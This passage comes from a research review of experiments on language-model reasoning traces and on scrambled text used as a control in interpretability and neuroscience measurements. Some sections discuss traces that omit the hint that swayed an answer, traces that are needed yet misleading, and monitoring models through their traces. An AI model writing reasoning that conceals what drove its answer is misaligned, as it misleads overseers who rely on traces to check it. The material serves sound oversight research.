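They sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. If *n* traces led to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned the hint, the estimate for one question is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor hint, the estimate for Gemma came close to 90% with 16 traces, while the estimates for the other two small models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or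 took the form of black squares beside an answer, drawing more traces made little difference for any of the three models.

An estimate like this tends to rise with *k* even if the model mentions the hint only by chance. Zaman and Srivastava reply that chance would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. However, someone monitoring a model usually sees only one trace, so it doesn't help them that another attempt might have mentioned the hint.

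Their second argument is stronger. They gave the models the question *without* the hint, together with a trace *c*ₕ that a model had written with the hint in view but that never mentioned it. The indirect effect of the hint is the average of

*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*),

where *x* is the plain question, *c* the trace written without the hint, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer. With the professor hint, this was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three benchmarks. The hint had changed the reasoning, and the reasoning then changed the answer, so the trace was more than a justification added afterwards.

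The program that judged whether a trace mentioned the hint was unreliable. Only 36% of the traces it marked did mention the hint, and it found only 31% of all the traces that mentioned it. The researchers repeated the filler and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Their evidence shows that these traces influenced the answers, but a hint can affect the answer through a trace that still misleads the reader. If the professor's opinion leads a model to collect arguments for A, those arguments may really produce the answer, but the reader won't learn why the model looked for arguments on that side. This omission may not matter much to someone checking the arguments, but someone trying to find out whether the model defers to authority needs to know about the hint.

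## Training on shuffled, swapped or wrong reasoning

Editing a finished reasoning trace tests how a model reads reasoning. Researchers train models on scrambled traces to find out what kind of reasoning a model needs to write. Each training example pairs a problem with a scrambled trace and the correct answer, so the trained model writes a scrambled trace before it answers. The lower baseline is usually a model trained on the same problems and answers without traces.

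The results conflict most over *swapped traces*, which are well-formed but belong to a different problem. In one study, models trained on swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning, but in another, such models did worse than models trained on no reasoning.

### Swapped traces in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The reasoning traces used for training came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* adds each candidate cell's number of moves from the start to its horizontal plus vertical distance from the goal, then explores the cell with the lowest total. The trace lists every cell the algorithm considers or explores, with both numbers, and the answer follows as a list of moves. A program can replay the trace and check each line.

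The researchers trained on 500,000 loop-free mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm. For the swapped version, they reassigned the traces at random but kept each maze's correct path. They then tested the models on five kinds of maze, with 1,000 mazes of each kind.

| Test mazes | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No traces | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 79.9% | 83.3% | 10.0% | 105% |
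| Loop-free, with many short dead ends | 83.2% | 85.0% | 6.9% | 102% |
| Loop-free, with long corridors | 54.0% | 52.6% | 0.0% | 97% |
| Cave-like, with loops | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.1% | – |
| Randomly placed walls | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | – |

The 3.4-point lead in the first row could be due to chance, but the swapped traces clearly did no harm. They gave a large advantage in a second experiment, which used mazes with randomly placed walls for training. On new mazes of that kind, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. Training both again from different starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

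Mixing swapped and unswapped traces worked less well. With a smaller training set, models solved 64.7% of mazes when a quarter of the traces were swapped and 60.0% when three-quarters were. Accuracy rose again when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent but don't need to be correct.

They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others. The effect of swapped traces should be measured against Qwen fine-tuned without traces, rather than against the model before fine-tuning, which solved far fewer mazes than the swapped version. Fine-tuned without traces, Qwen already solved 99.7% of the mazes like those in training, so traces could add almost nothing there. On the long-corridor mazes, correct traces raised the share solved from 78.2% to 99.3%, while swapped traces gave no improvement,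 at 76.6%.

### Swapped traces in school mathematics

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a program that generates artificial school mathematics problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has.

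All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees. Each has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which reduces to 16. Multiplying 21 by 16 gives 336, which reduces to 14. A checker can compare every step of a trace with the problem, and it accepts the trace as *valid* if each step uses the right quantities, defined earlier, and the arithmetic is correct.

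The researchers trained small 12-layer models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23. Always answering 0 would score about 15%, because multiplying anything by 0 gives 0.

A model trained on swapped traces received a problem in which a bass had 11 of one kind of bone and a shark had the same number of another. It wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, in which every quantity was zero, and then correctly answered that the shark had 11 bones.

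Within the training range, this model solved 81.7% of problems, compared with 87.6% for a model trained without traces and 100% for one trained on valid traces. Short problems dominate the average, and the gaps widen as problems get longer.

| Operations | Valid traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 82.3% | 94.4% |
| 9 | 100.0% | 56.7% | 72.9% |
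| 11 | 100.0% | 29.7% | 48.9% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% | 24.7% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% | 18.0% |

The retained share for swapped traces is below zero at every length where the floor leaves room for improvement. Beyond the training range, the model trained on swapped traces scored little better than always answering 0. Choosing swapped traces with the same number of operations as the real solution made almost no difference.

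#### Shuffling only the beginning

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces in which they shuffled all the tokens from the first 10%, 30%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the sentences together as one block and left the remaining sentences intact. The percentages in parentheses below are retained shares, with the no-trace model as the floor.

| Sentences shuffled | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
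|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% | 99.9 (99%) | 98.5 (100%) | 83.9 (101%) | 60.1 (105%) |
| 30% | 98.6 (89%) | 74.9 (68%) | 43.5 (39%) | 27.8 (25%) |
| 50% | 93.5 (48%) | 42.9 (25%) | 18.4 (1%) | 15.0 (below 0) |
| 100% | 66.6 (below 0) | 4.8 (below 0) | 1.8 (below 0) | 1.2 (below 0) |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

With 30% of the sentences shuffled, the model kept about two-thirds of the benefit at 15 operations and two-fifths at 20. In a second training run, the shares were somewhat lower, at 60% and 31%. The scores below the guessing level occurred because models trained on heavily shuffled traces often never stopped writing on long problems.

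The paper emphasises that none of the shuffled models ever produced a valid trace. They could not have, because the checker rejects any trace with a jumbled block. The steps after the block are usually well formed, and they depend on what the block contains. In one trace, the jumble included the symbols B and K and the numbers 13 and 22. The readable steps after it used B = 13 and K = 22, which were the correct values for two quantities in the problem. In another, the first readable step used a 5 from the block where it should have used 19, and the error carried through to the answer.

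So the models apparently worked out the early quantities without writing readable steps, then continued in the usual way. The result shows that a trace can be useful even when a person can't read part of it, but not that the model can do without the reasoning.

### Fine-tuning a large model on long traces

Most developers start from a pretrained model, as Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces written by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The traces include false starts, checks and changes of approach, and all reach the right answer. They had another model divide each trace into steps, which they shuffled, deleted or replaced with steps from other problems. They left the worked solution after each trace unchanged.

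They tested the resulting models on four mathematics benchmarks. The models' scores can reasonably be compared with two floors. The first is the model before fine-tuning, which shows how much of the total gain remains. The second is a model fine-tuned on the worked solutions alone, with every reasoning step deleted. It shows how much of the traces' own contribution remains, and it is the closer match to the no-trace models above.

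| Change to the training traces | Average accuracy | Retained share, floor before fine-tuning (54.2%) | Retained share, floor with steps deleted (49.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Half of the digits replaced | 64.2% | 83% | 88% |
| Different traces, all with wrong answers | 63.1% | 73% | 81% |
| 70% of the digits replaced | 62.0% | 64% | 74% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% | Below 0 | Below 0 |
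| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% | 67% | 76% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% | 25% | 46% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% | 16% | 39% |
| All steps taken from other problems | 44.5% | Below 0 | Below 0 |

Shuffling every step removed all but a small part of the gain, based on the four scores the paper lists for the original model, which average 54.2%. The paper gives that average as 56.7%, which would mean that no gain remained.

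Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. Shuffling did hurt much more than corrupting digits, but the effect of content is larger than they suggest. They treat the 4.3-point loss from replacing 70% of the digits as small. Intact traces had raised the average by only 12.1 points, so the corruption removed 36% of the gain. (With the paper's own average for the original model, the gain is 9.6 points and the loss is 45% of it.)

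In the digit test, replacing 70% of digits with random ones from 0 to 9 is also milder than it sounds, because the correct digit still appears in a given place 37% of the time, while each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A model that learns the most likely digit can still learn the right one. When all the digits are random, the correct digit is no more likely than any other, which may explain why accuracy fell from 62.0% to 2.7%.

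Small differences in the table are unreliable. AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, which is the entire loss the paper reports on AIME from corrupting half of the digits. Removing 20% of the sentences with words such as "wait" lowered the average more than removing half of them, which is another sign of noise. The drop from shuffling all the steps, about 10 points, is too large to dismiss as noise.

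The models trained on shuffled steps copied the style of reasoning but not its order. More than 92% of their responses began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Models trained on steps from other problems would write "Case 2" without first writing "Case 1".

#### How wrong is a wrong trace?

A trace with the wrong answer may contain mostly good reasoning. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, inspected ten such traces from a Gemma model and found only minor problems in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. One gave the number of possible course schedules for a student as 3 + 3 + 3, which counts some schedules twice but equals the correct total of 9.

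They fine-tuned the much smaller Gemma-2-2B on different traces for a set of competition problems. Its accuracy was 17% after training on correct solutions written by people, 19% on model-written traces that ended in wrong answers, and 23% on model-written traces that ended in correct ones. To test reasoning that was wrong throughout, they had a model write traces with invented formulas and false lemmas. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of these traces in the training data grew, from 18% at a quarter to 8% when there was nothing else. The original model had scored 12% without examples, so training only on these traces made it worse.

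Correct answers mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Three models scored 34–38% after training on traces that reached the target and 16–21% after training on traces that missed it.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

Even models trained only on valid traces sometimes reach correct answers with invalid ones, and they do so more often on harder problems. In the iGSM experiment, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. The maze models showed the same pattern. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on a limited range of trace lengths. Within that range, 12% of its correct paths came with invalid traces, compared with 48% for the hardest mazes.

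The iGSM errors suggest that the models may have reached many of these answers by following their invalid traces and being lucky, rather than by some hidden route. At 23 operations, 750 correct answers had invalid traces. In 377 of these, the checker flagged a step for using the wrong quantity. In 234 of those cases, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one. One trace, for example, used the number of an owl's cells where the problem called for the number of its organs, but both were zero. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero erased the error.

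Most of the other invalid traces were malformed, often because they used an undefined symbol. A reader could spot that without knowing the problem. But just over half of the 750 looked fine on their own, and a reader could find the mistake only by comparing them with the problem.

Validity was still a good guide to correctness. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces led to the right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. (A valid trace can have a wrong answer because the checker does not test whether a step combines its quantities in the right way.)

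#### Does a tidy trace show planning?

Earlier researchers noticed that iGSM models compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces also computed only those quantities. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, the share of its traces without unnecessary steps fell from 99.9% to 40% at 15 operations.

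They also changed the question but kept the rest of the problem the same. The question normally asks about the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When it asked about another quantity, the ordinary model sometimes kept calculating toward the last one. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. This shows some habit carried over from training, but more than 96% of the traces still had no unnecessary steps.

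The extra steps did not seem to hurt. At 23 operations, two models trained to compute everything scored 68.7% and 67.0%, while two trained on minimal traces scored 58.0% and 47.3%.

### Reinforcement learning after corrupted training

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The reward usually depends only on the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning can repair the effects of fine-tuning on bad traces.

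The researchers used OLMo-2-1B, a small pretrained model, and the GSM8K math problems. They studied the model's own mistakes, then inserted six common kinds, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into correct reasoning traces and carried each error through to the end. They varied the kind of error, its position, the share of corrupted traces, and whether the trace, the answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 training sets, including the original. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

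With fine-tuning alone, accuracy was 43.6% after training on clean traces and averaged 13.8% when every example was corrupted. Reinforcement learning on the original problems then raised every version to about 60%. The average for corrupted traces stayed within half a point of the result for clean traces, and the worst single version was 1.8 points below it. Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning reached only 35.0%, so fine-tuning helped even when the traces were corrupted.

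The model may have learned little more than the format from fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned it on eight three-line examples, each with a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, and it reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning. They suggest that the model learns the form of an answer from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. The scoring program accepted answers only in an exact format, which the model had trouble following without fine-tuning, so part of the gap between 35.0% and 60% may come from formatting.

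The 69.3% figure needs some caution, because eight examples with *correct* sums led to only 60.9%. False sums are unlikely to train a model better than true ones, so the 8-point difference suggests that results vary a good deal between runs. The experiment also covered only one small model and one set of fairly easy problems.

This study did not measure whether valid reasoning recovered along with accuracy. Valmeekam and colleagues measured both in models that solve mazes. They trained one model on correct traces from randomly walled mazes. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths that had valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. The models trained on swapped traces also became more accurate, though all their traces remained invalid.

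### Why the results disagree

Consistency alone can't explain when traces help. The swapped traces in iGSM were as uniform in style as those in the mazes, yet the model trained on them did worse than one trained without traces. But consistency may explain why mixtures did worse in the maze experiment. A model trained only on irrelevant traces can learn to ignore them when it writes the path, while a model trained on both relevant and irrelevant traces has to learn when to rely on them.

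The extra tokens might help regardless of their content, as filler can in models trained to use it. But swapped traces also added tokens in iGSM and gave no benefit. In the mazes, swapped traces may instead have helped during training. An A\* trace from any maze shows which cells are neighbours and how far they are from a goal, so it teaches the model about the grid. The model without traces had to learn this from the paths alone and solved only 10% of the mazes. Training on meaningless filler of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

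Prior knowledge explains more of the results from pretrained models. Qwen2.5-32B already solved 85% of one of the four benchmarks before fine-tuning, so it had less to learn from the traces, and a wrong number in a trace would not necessarily teach it bad arithmetic. The style of the traces may also matter. Chandra and colleagues had a model paraphrase the human-written solutions without changing their reasoning, which raised Gemma-2-9B's accuracy from 30% to 37%. They attribute this to the paraphrases being closer to what the model would write itself.

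#### How many steps a model can take without writing

The content of a trace should matter most when a problem requires many steps in sequence. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones, which limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it outputs a token. Once it outputs an intermediate result, it can take that result as input at the first layer and continue from there. Irrelevant tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't carry a result forward in this way.

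Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah make this argument precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They define a model's *opaque serial depth* as the length of the longest computation it can do without passing through interpretable intermediate steps, such as a written trace, and they calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models. If a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps than the limit allows, the model can't solve it without writing some of those steps down.

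The iGSM results fit this account well. The 12-layer model trained without traces solved nearly all problems with up to five operations, but its accuracy declined steadily on longer ones, while the model trained with valid traces continued to solve them. Long problems were rarer in training, which may have made them harder to learn without a trace, but the model with valid traces learned them from the same number of examples.

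The maze results are less of an exception than they seem. A maze answer is a long list of moves, so the model can continue working as it writes the path, whereas an iGSM answer is a single number. Puduppully and colleagues add that the unfamiliar mazes had different layouts on a grid of the same size, while their own harder problems required more steps. Valmeekam and colleagues tested longer searches but report those results only for a model trained on correct traces. It is not yet known whether swapped traces would still help on much harder mazes.

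### Are traces a record of thinking?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating reasoning traces as thoughts. (The group overlaps with the teams behind the maze and iGSM studies.) Phrases such as "aha" and "wait" occur throughout human writing, so a model can learn to produce them without anything like a sudden insight. Training usually rewards only the answer, so it doesn't directly favor valid steps. The group also cites its own work on question answering, in which models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers did better than models fine-tuned on correct traces.

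Kambhampati and colleagues speculate that a trace works like an addition to the prompt. In their account, training finds some extra text *A* that makes the model more likely to solve a task *T* when it reads both than when it reads *T* alone. *A* does not have to make sense to a person to have this effect. They also warn that traces can create misplaced trust. In an experiment with people who could not check the answers, showing a trace or a summary of it made them more likely to accept wrong answers. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking the solution rather than the trace.

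Their argument is more convincing as a case against treating a plausible trace as proof that an answer is right than as a case that content is unimportant. The maze result that most directly supports the claim about content did not hold in iGSM, and disappeared when the same group fine-tuned a pretrained model. In iGSM, only mostly intact traces worked on long problems. The prompt-addition view is compatible with this, since the most useful addition to a long problem may be its correct intermediate results.

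Researchers who want to monitor models through their traces also rely on this limit on how many steps a model can do without writing them down. If a task is too long to complete without writing, a monitor has a chance of seeing part of the work. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that a related measure has grown only slowly in openly available models in recent years and mostly follows the number of layers. They want developers to report it because some new designs could let models do much more without writing anything down.

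However, a model may need its trace and still write one that misleads a reader. The models trained on partly shuffled traces stored correct values in an order no person could follow. The model trained on valid traces needed its own traces most on the longest problems, where they were least often valid.

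## Scrambled text as a control for internal representations and confidence scores

Researchers also use scrambled text to check measurements that supposedly reflect meaning, such as how similarly two models represent a set of sentences, how well a model's internal states predict brain activity, or how confident a model is in its reasoning. If a measurement does reflect meaning, it should change when scrambling disrupts the meaning but keeps the words.

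### Agreement between models

*Representational similarity* is how closely two models match in the distances they place between sentences in their internal states. Researchers compare these distances because they can't compare the states number by number. One model may represent a sentence with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and the tenth number in one has no particular connection to the tenth in the other.

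The example below uses three sentences: "The dog chased the cat", "A puppy ran after a kitten" and "The bank raised its rates". Its distances are invented.

| Pair | Model 1, intact | Model 2, intact | Model 2, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and puppy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Dog and bank | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Puppy and bank | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

On intact text, both models rank the pairs in the same order, so the correlation between their rankings is 1. When Model 2 processes scrambled sentences, the first two pairs swap places in its ranking and the correlation falls to 0.5. A correlation near zero would mean that one model's distances don't help predict the other's.

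Wu and Khosla made this comparison between pairs drawn from 16 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They averaged each model's vectors over all the tokens in a sentence, and defined the distance between two sentences as one minus the correlation between their averaged vectors. In each pair, one model received 750 intact sentences and the other received either the same sentences or an altered version of them.

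| What the second model read | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same sentences | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.44 |
| The same words in random order | 0.22 |
| Only the content words and negations, in random order | 0.21 |

Paraphrasing changed the words but kept the meaning, and agreement barely fell. Scrambling kept the words, and agreement fell by more than half.

Scrambling had a larger effect in deeper layers. In the first layer, agreement was nearly as high with scrambled sentences as with intact ones, and higher than with paraphrases. In later layers, agreement with paraphrases was closer to the intact level, while agreement with scrambled sentences was further below it. The early layers seem to reflect mainly which words are present.

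*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found a similar pattern with single words. The researchers placed about 300 words in short prompts, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by" followed by the word, and compared how different models arranged the words internally. The arrangements were more alike with real prompts than with scrambled ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers. But the scrambling pooled the words of all six prompts before reassigning them, so it changed which words appeared together as well as their order.

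#### What the models agree about

Wu and Khosla also gave one model sentences such as "The president advised the doctor" and the other the same sentences with the roles reversed. The models' agreement hardly changed, so its fall after scrambling does not show that it depends on who did what to whom. Agreement fell much more, from 0.43 to 0.18, when they changed whether a sentence was negative, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". Those pairs also differ in wording, but the gap grew through the middle layers, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation.

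The measure may be too coarse to detect a role reversal. A sentence about a president and a doctor will probably stay closer to other sentences about officials than to sentences about bicycles, whoever gives the advice. The models also agree much less about similar sentences. On ordinary web text, agreement was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but about 0.10 when Wu and Khosla counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 0.5%.

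### Word overlap inside a single model

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested these finer distinctions within individual models. Each item has an original sentence, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the original's words but means something else. In an invented example, the original is "A red ball lies under the green chair", the paraphrase is "Beneath the green chair there is a red ball", and the distractor is "A green ball lies under the red chair". A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor, which would happen a third of the time if the distances were random.

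Errors caused by shared words occurred throughout the Llama and Gemma models, though less often in later layers. Training a model specifically to represent meaning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. Two such models were almost perfect when the distractor changed a name or other entity, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as colour, or a relation between objects.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained probes to identify each token. The probes did well in the early layers, did worst around the middle, and improved somewhat in later layers. Scores on several tests of meaning also dipped in the middle layers, so the models did not simply replace information about words with information about meaning as depth increased.

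These results are compatible with the large effect of scrambling because the distractors are well-formed sentences. A representation can change greatly when a sentence's words are scrambled, but hardly change when the same words are rearranged into a sentence that describes a different event. To learn whether a similarity score captures that difference in meaning, researchers need to test it on such sentence pairs as well as on scrambled text.

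### Predicting brain activity

Researchers also fit formulas that predict recorded brain activity from a language model's representation of a text, then test them on new text. Scrambling the text can show which of its properties the predictions depend on.

Using altered sentences, Kauf and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the similarity between language models and the brain's language areas comes mainly from the content of the words and less from syntactic structure. Word order often repeats what the words already reveal, so this result does not show that the brain ignores word order.

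The choice of text can also change the outcome of such a comparison, as Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, showed with recordings of two people who each viewed 10,000 photographs. The researchers predicted the responses from a written description of each photograph, then added features that a vision model had extracted from the image. They measured what the image features contributed as

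Δ(*L*) = *r*(*V* + *L*) − *r*(*L*),

where *L* is the description, *V* the image features, and *r* the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted for noise in the recordings. A small Δ suggests that the description already covers most of what the image features could predict.

The descriptions were either short captions, averaging about 10 words, or transcribed spoken narratives of about 41 words. The next table gives results for one person's scene-processing areas. (Some differences are off by 0.001 because of rounding.)

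| Description | Image and text | Text only | Added by the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caption | 0.642 | 0.546 | 0.095 |
| Narrative | 0.641 | 0.557 | 0.084 |
| Four captions joined together | 0.659 | 0.606 | 0.053 |
| One caption, scrambled | 0.621 | 0.091 | 0.531 |
| Narrative, scrambled | 0.622 | 0.213 | 0.409 |
| Four captions, scrambled | 0.621 | 0.195 | 0.426 |

When the texts are about the same length, captions seem to capture more of what these brain areas respond to than narratives do. The image adds less to four captions joined together than to one narrative. Comparing a narrative with a single caption, which is a quarter as long, gives the opposite result. The same reversal occurred in the second participant.

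Length may not be the only cause, since the four captions came from four different people. Which part of a narrative was used also mattered. When the researchers cut the narratives to caption length, taking words from the middle instead of the beginning changed Δ by about 0.02, more than the original difference between captions and narratives.

#### Scrambled descriptions

Nadolskis and colleagues scrambled descriptions by replacing their content words with others from the same collection. "A black dog runs under a blue sky" might become "A silver table jumps under a green sea". This keeps the length and sentence structure but removes the words that describe the particular photograph.

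When one caption was compared with a narrative, Δ differed by 0.122 between their scrambled versions, about ten times the difference between the intact versions. Using four captions to match the narrative's length reduced the scrambled difference to 0.017. The combined score was 0.621 or 0.622 in every case, so the scrambled text added almost nothing to the image features. The difference in Δ therefore came from how well the scrambled text predicted brain activity by itself.

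The number of determiners in a narrative, words such as "a" and "the", predicted activity in these scene areas better than one might expect, with a correlation of 0.14 in one person and 0.16 in the other. This may be because people write or say more about busier photographs. Whatever the reason, a description can predict brain activity without any information about which objects are in the picture.

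With intact text, the difference between four captions and a narrative in the face-processing areas was −0.040 in both people. With scrambled text, it was −0.062 in one and −0.052 in the other. A researcher who saw only the intact result might have attributed the difference to what the captions said about the photographs, but it was at least as large after those words were gone.

### Confidence scores for choosing an answer

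Developers can improve a model's accuracy by having it answer a question several times and choosing one of the answers. One cheap way to choose is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own text. The simplest score for a trace of *n* tokens is

(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁),

where *q* is the question and *t*ᵢ the *i*th token. A high score means the model found each token likely given the question and the text so far. People often assume that a high score also indicates sound reasoning.

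Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested that assumption by shuffling the steps of each trace before scoring it. They had three models with up to about 8 billion parameters write ten answers to each question in five mathematics, science and logic benchmarks. They selected answers using the score above and two others based on how concentrated the model's predictions were. In another test, they kept the steps in order but used a much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to calculate the scores.

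| Model that wrote the answers | Steps in order | Steps shuffled | Scored by the small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 43.9% | 44.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 45.0% | 43.8% | 44.1% |

These are averages of the paper's detailed results over all benchmarks and scores. The summary figures in its text and tables differ from these averages and from each other, but none shows a change of much more than 2 points from shuffling. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly reflect local fluency and are largely insensitive to logical structure. The small model's results support this, since it struggles with multi-step reasoning but chose answers nearly as well as the larger models.

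The baseline is the accuracy of choosing at random among the ten answers. Kim and Kim report it in only one case, 23.9% for Phi on GPQA-Diamond. In their detailed results for that case, selection scored 29.1% with ordered steps and 27.3% with shuffled steps. Shuffling may therefore have removed about 35% of the small gain over random choice, but this estimate is very rough because it rests on only 198 questions.

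The order of the steps could also affect the scores without changing which answer is selected, for example if shuffling lowered all ten answers' scores by the same amount. The experiment therefore shows that these scores can select answers without using that order, but it doesn't rule out that order affects the scores. Comparing each trace's score with that of its shuffled copy would test directly whether it does.

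Kim and Kim propose a replacement score intended to remove the contribution of local fluency. It subtracts half of the score each step receives on its own, without the question or the other steps. They report that it selects better answers and responds more to disruption, but their detailed results do not support either claim. The new score did worse than the ordinary one on all five benchmarks, averaging 57.9% against 58.6%. Shuffling lowered the new score by 1.0 points and the ordinary score by 1.3.

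### How the control text can mislead

Scrambling can change how the tokenizer splits words, so scrambled text can have a different number of tokens from the original even when it contains the same words. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measures how far models agree on which parts of a text receive the most attention. In one family of models, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. But the models read at most 2,048 tokens, which covered less text when the input was scrambled. The researchers therefore treat some of the gaps as provisional, though they think agreement is indeed higher on real text than on shuffled words.

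Researchers should check length in both words and tokens. Nadolskis and colleagues did this for their intact descriptions, where four captions averaged 48.1 tokens and a narrative averaged 47.0.

Distribution shift can affect these measurements as well as test scores. Wu and Khosla's scramble also removed punctuation, which could account for part of its effect. A version without punctuation but with the words in order would separate the effect of punctuation from that of word order. Nadolskis and colleagues ran a similar check by passing their captions through the scrambling software without replacing any words. The contribution of the image features changed by at most 0.00012 in the areas they checked, so the software was not responsible for the results.

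Agreement between models does not necessarily fall to zero when meaning disappears. When Wu and Khosla gave both models the same text, agreement was 0.38 for lists of real words, 0.34 for sentences with nonsense words in place of the content words, and 0.31 for lists of nonsense words. Some of the agreement evidently comes from the forms of words, so a researcher who assumes it would be zero without meaning will attribute too much of it to meaning.

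Shuffling also leaves the topic of a sentence largely intact. If the test sentences cover many subjects, two models may agree because both separate sentences about sport from sentences about banking. To test this, Wu and Khosla measured agreement within groups of 50 intact sentences that shared a context. The average was 0.46, close to the 0.48 across unrelated sentences, so broad differences in topic were not the main source of agreement. Scrambling the words of each sentence in these groups would show how much of that agreement depends on sentence structure when the topic stays the same.
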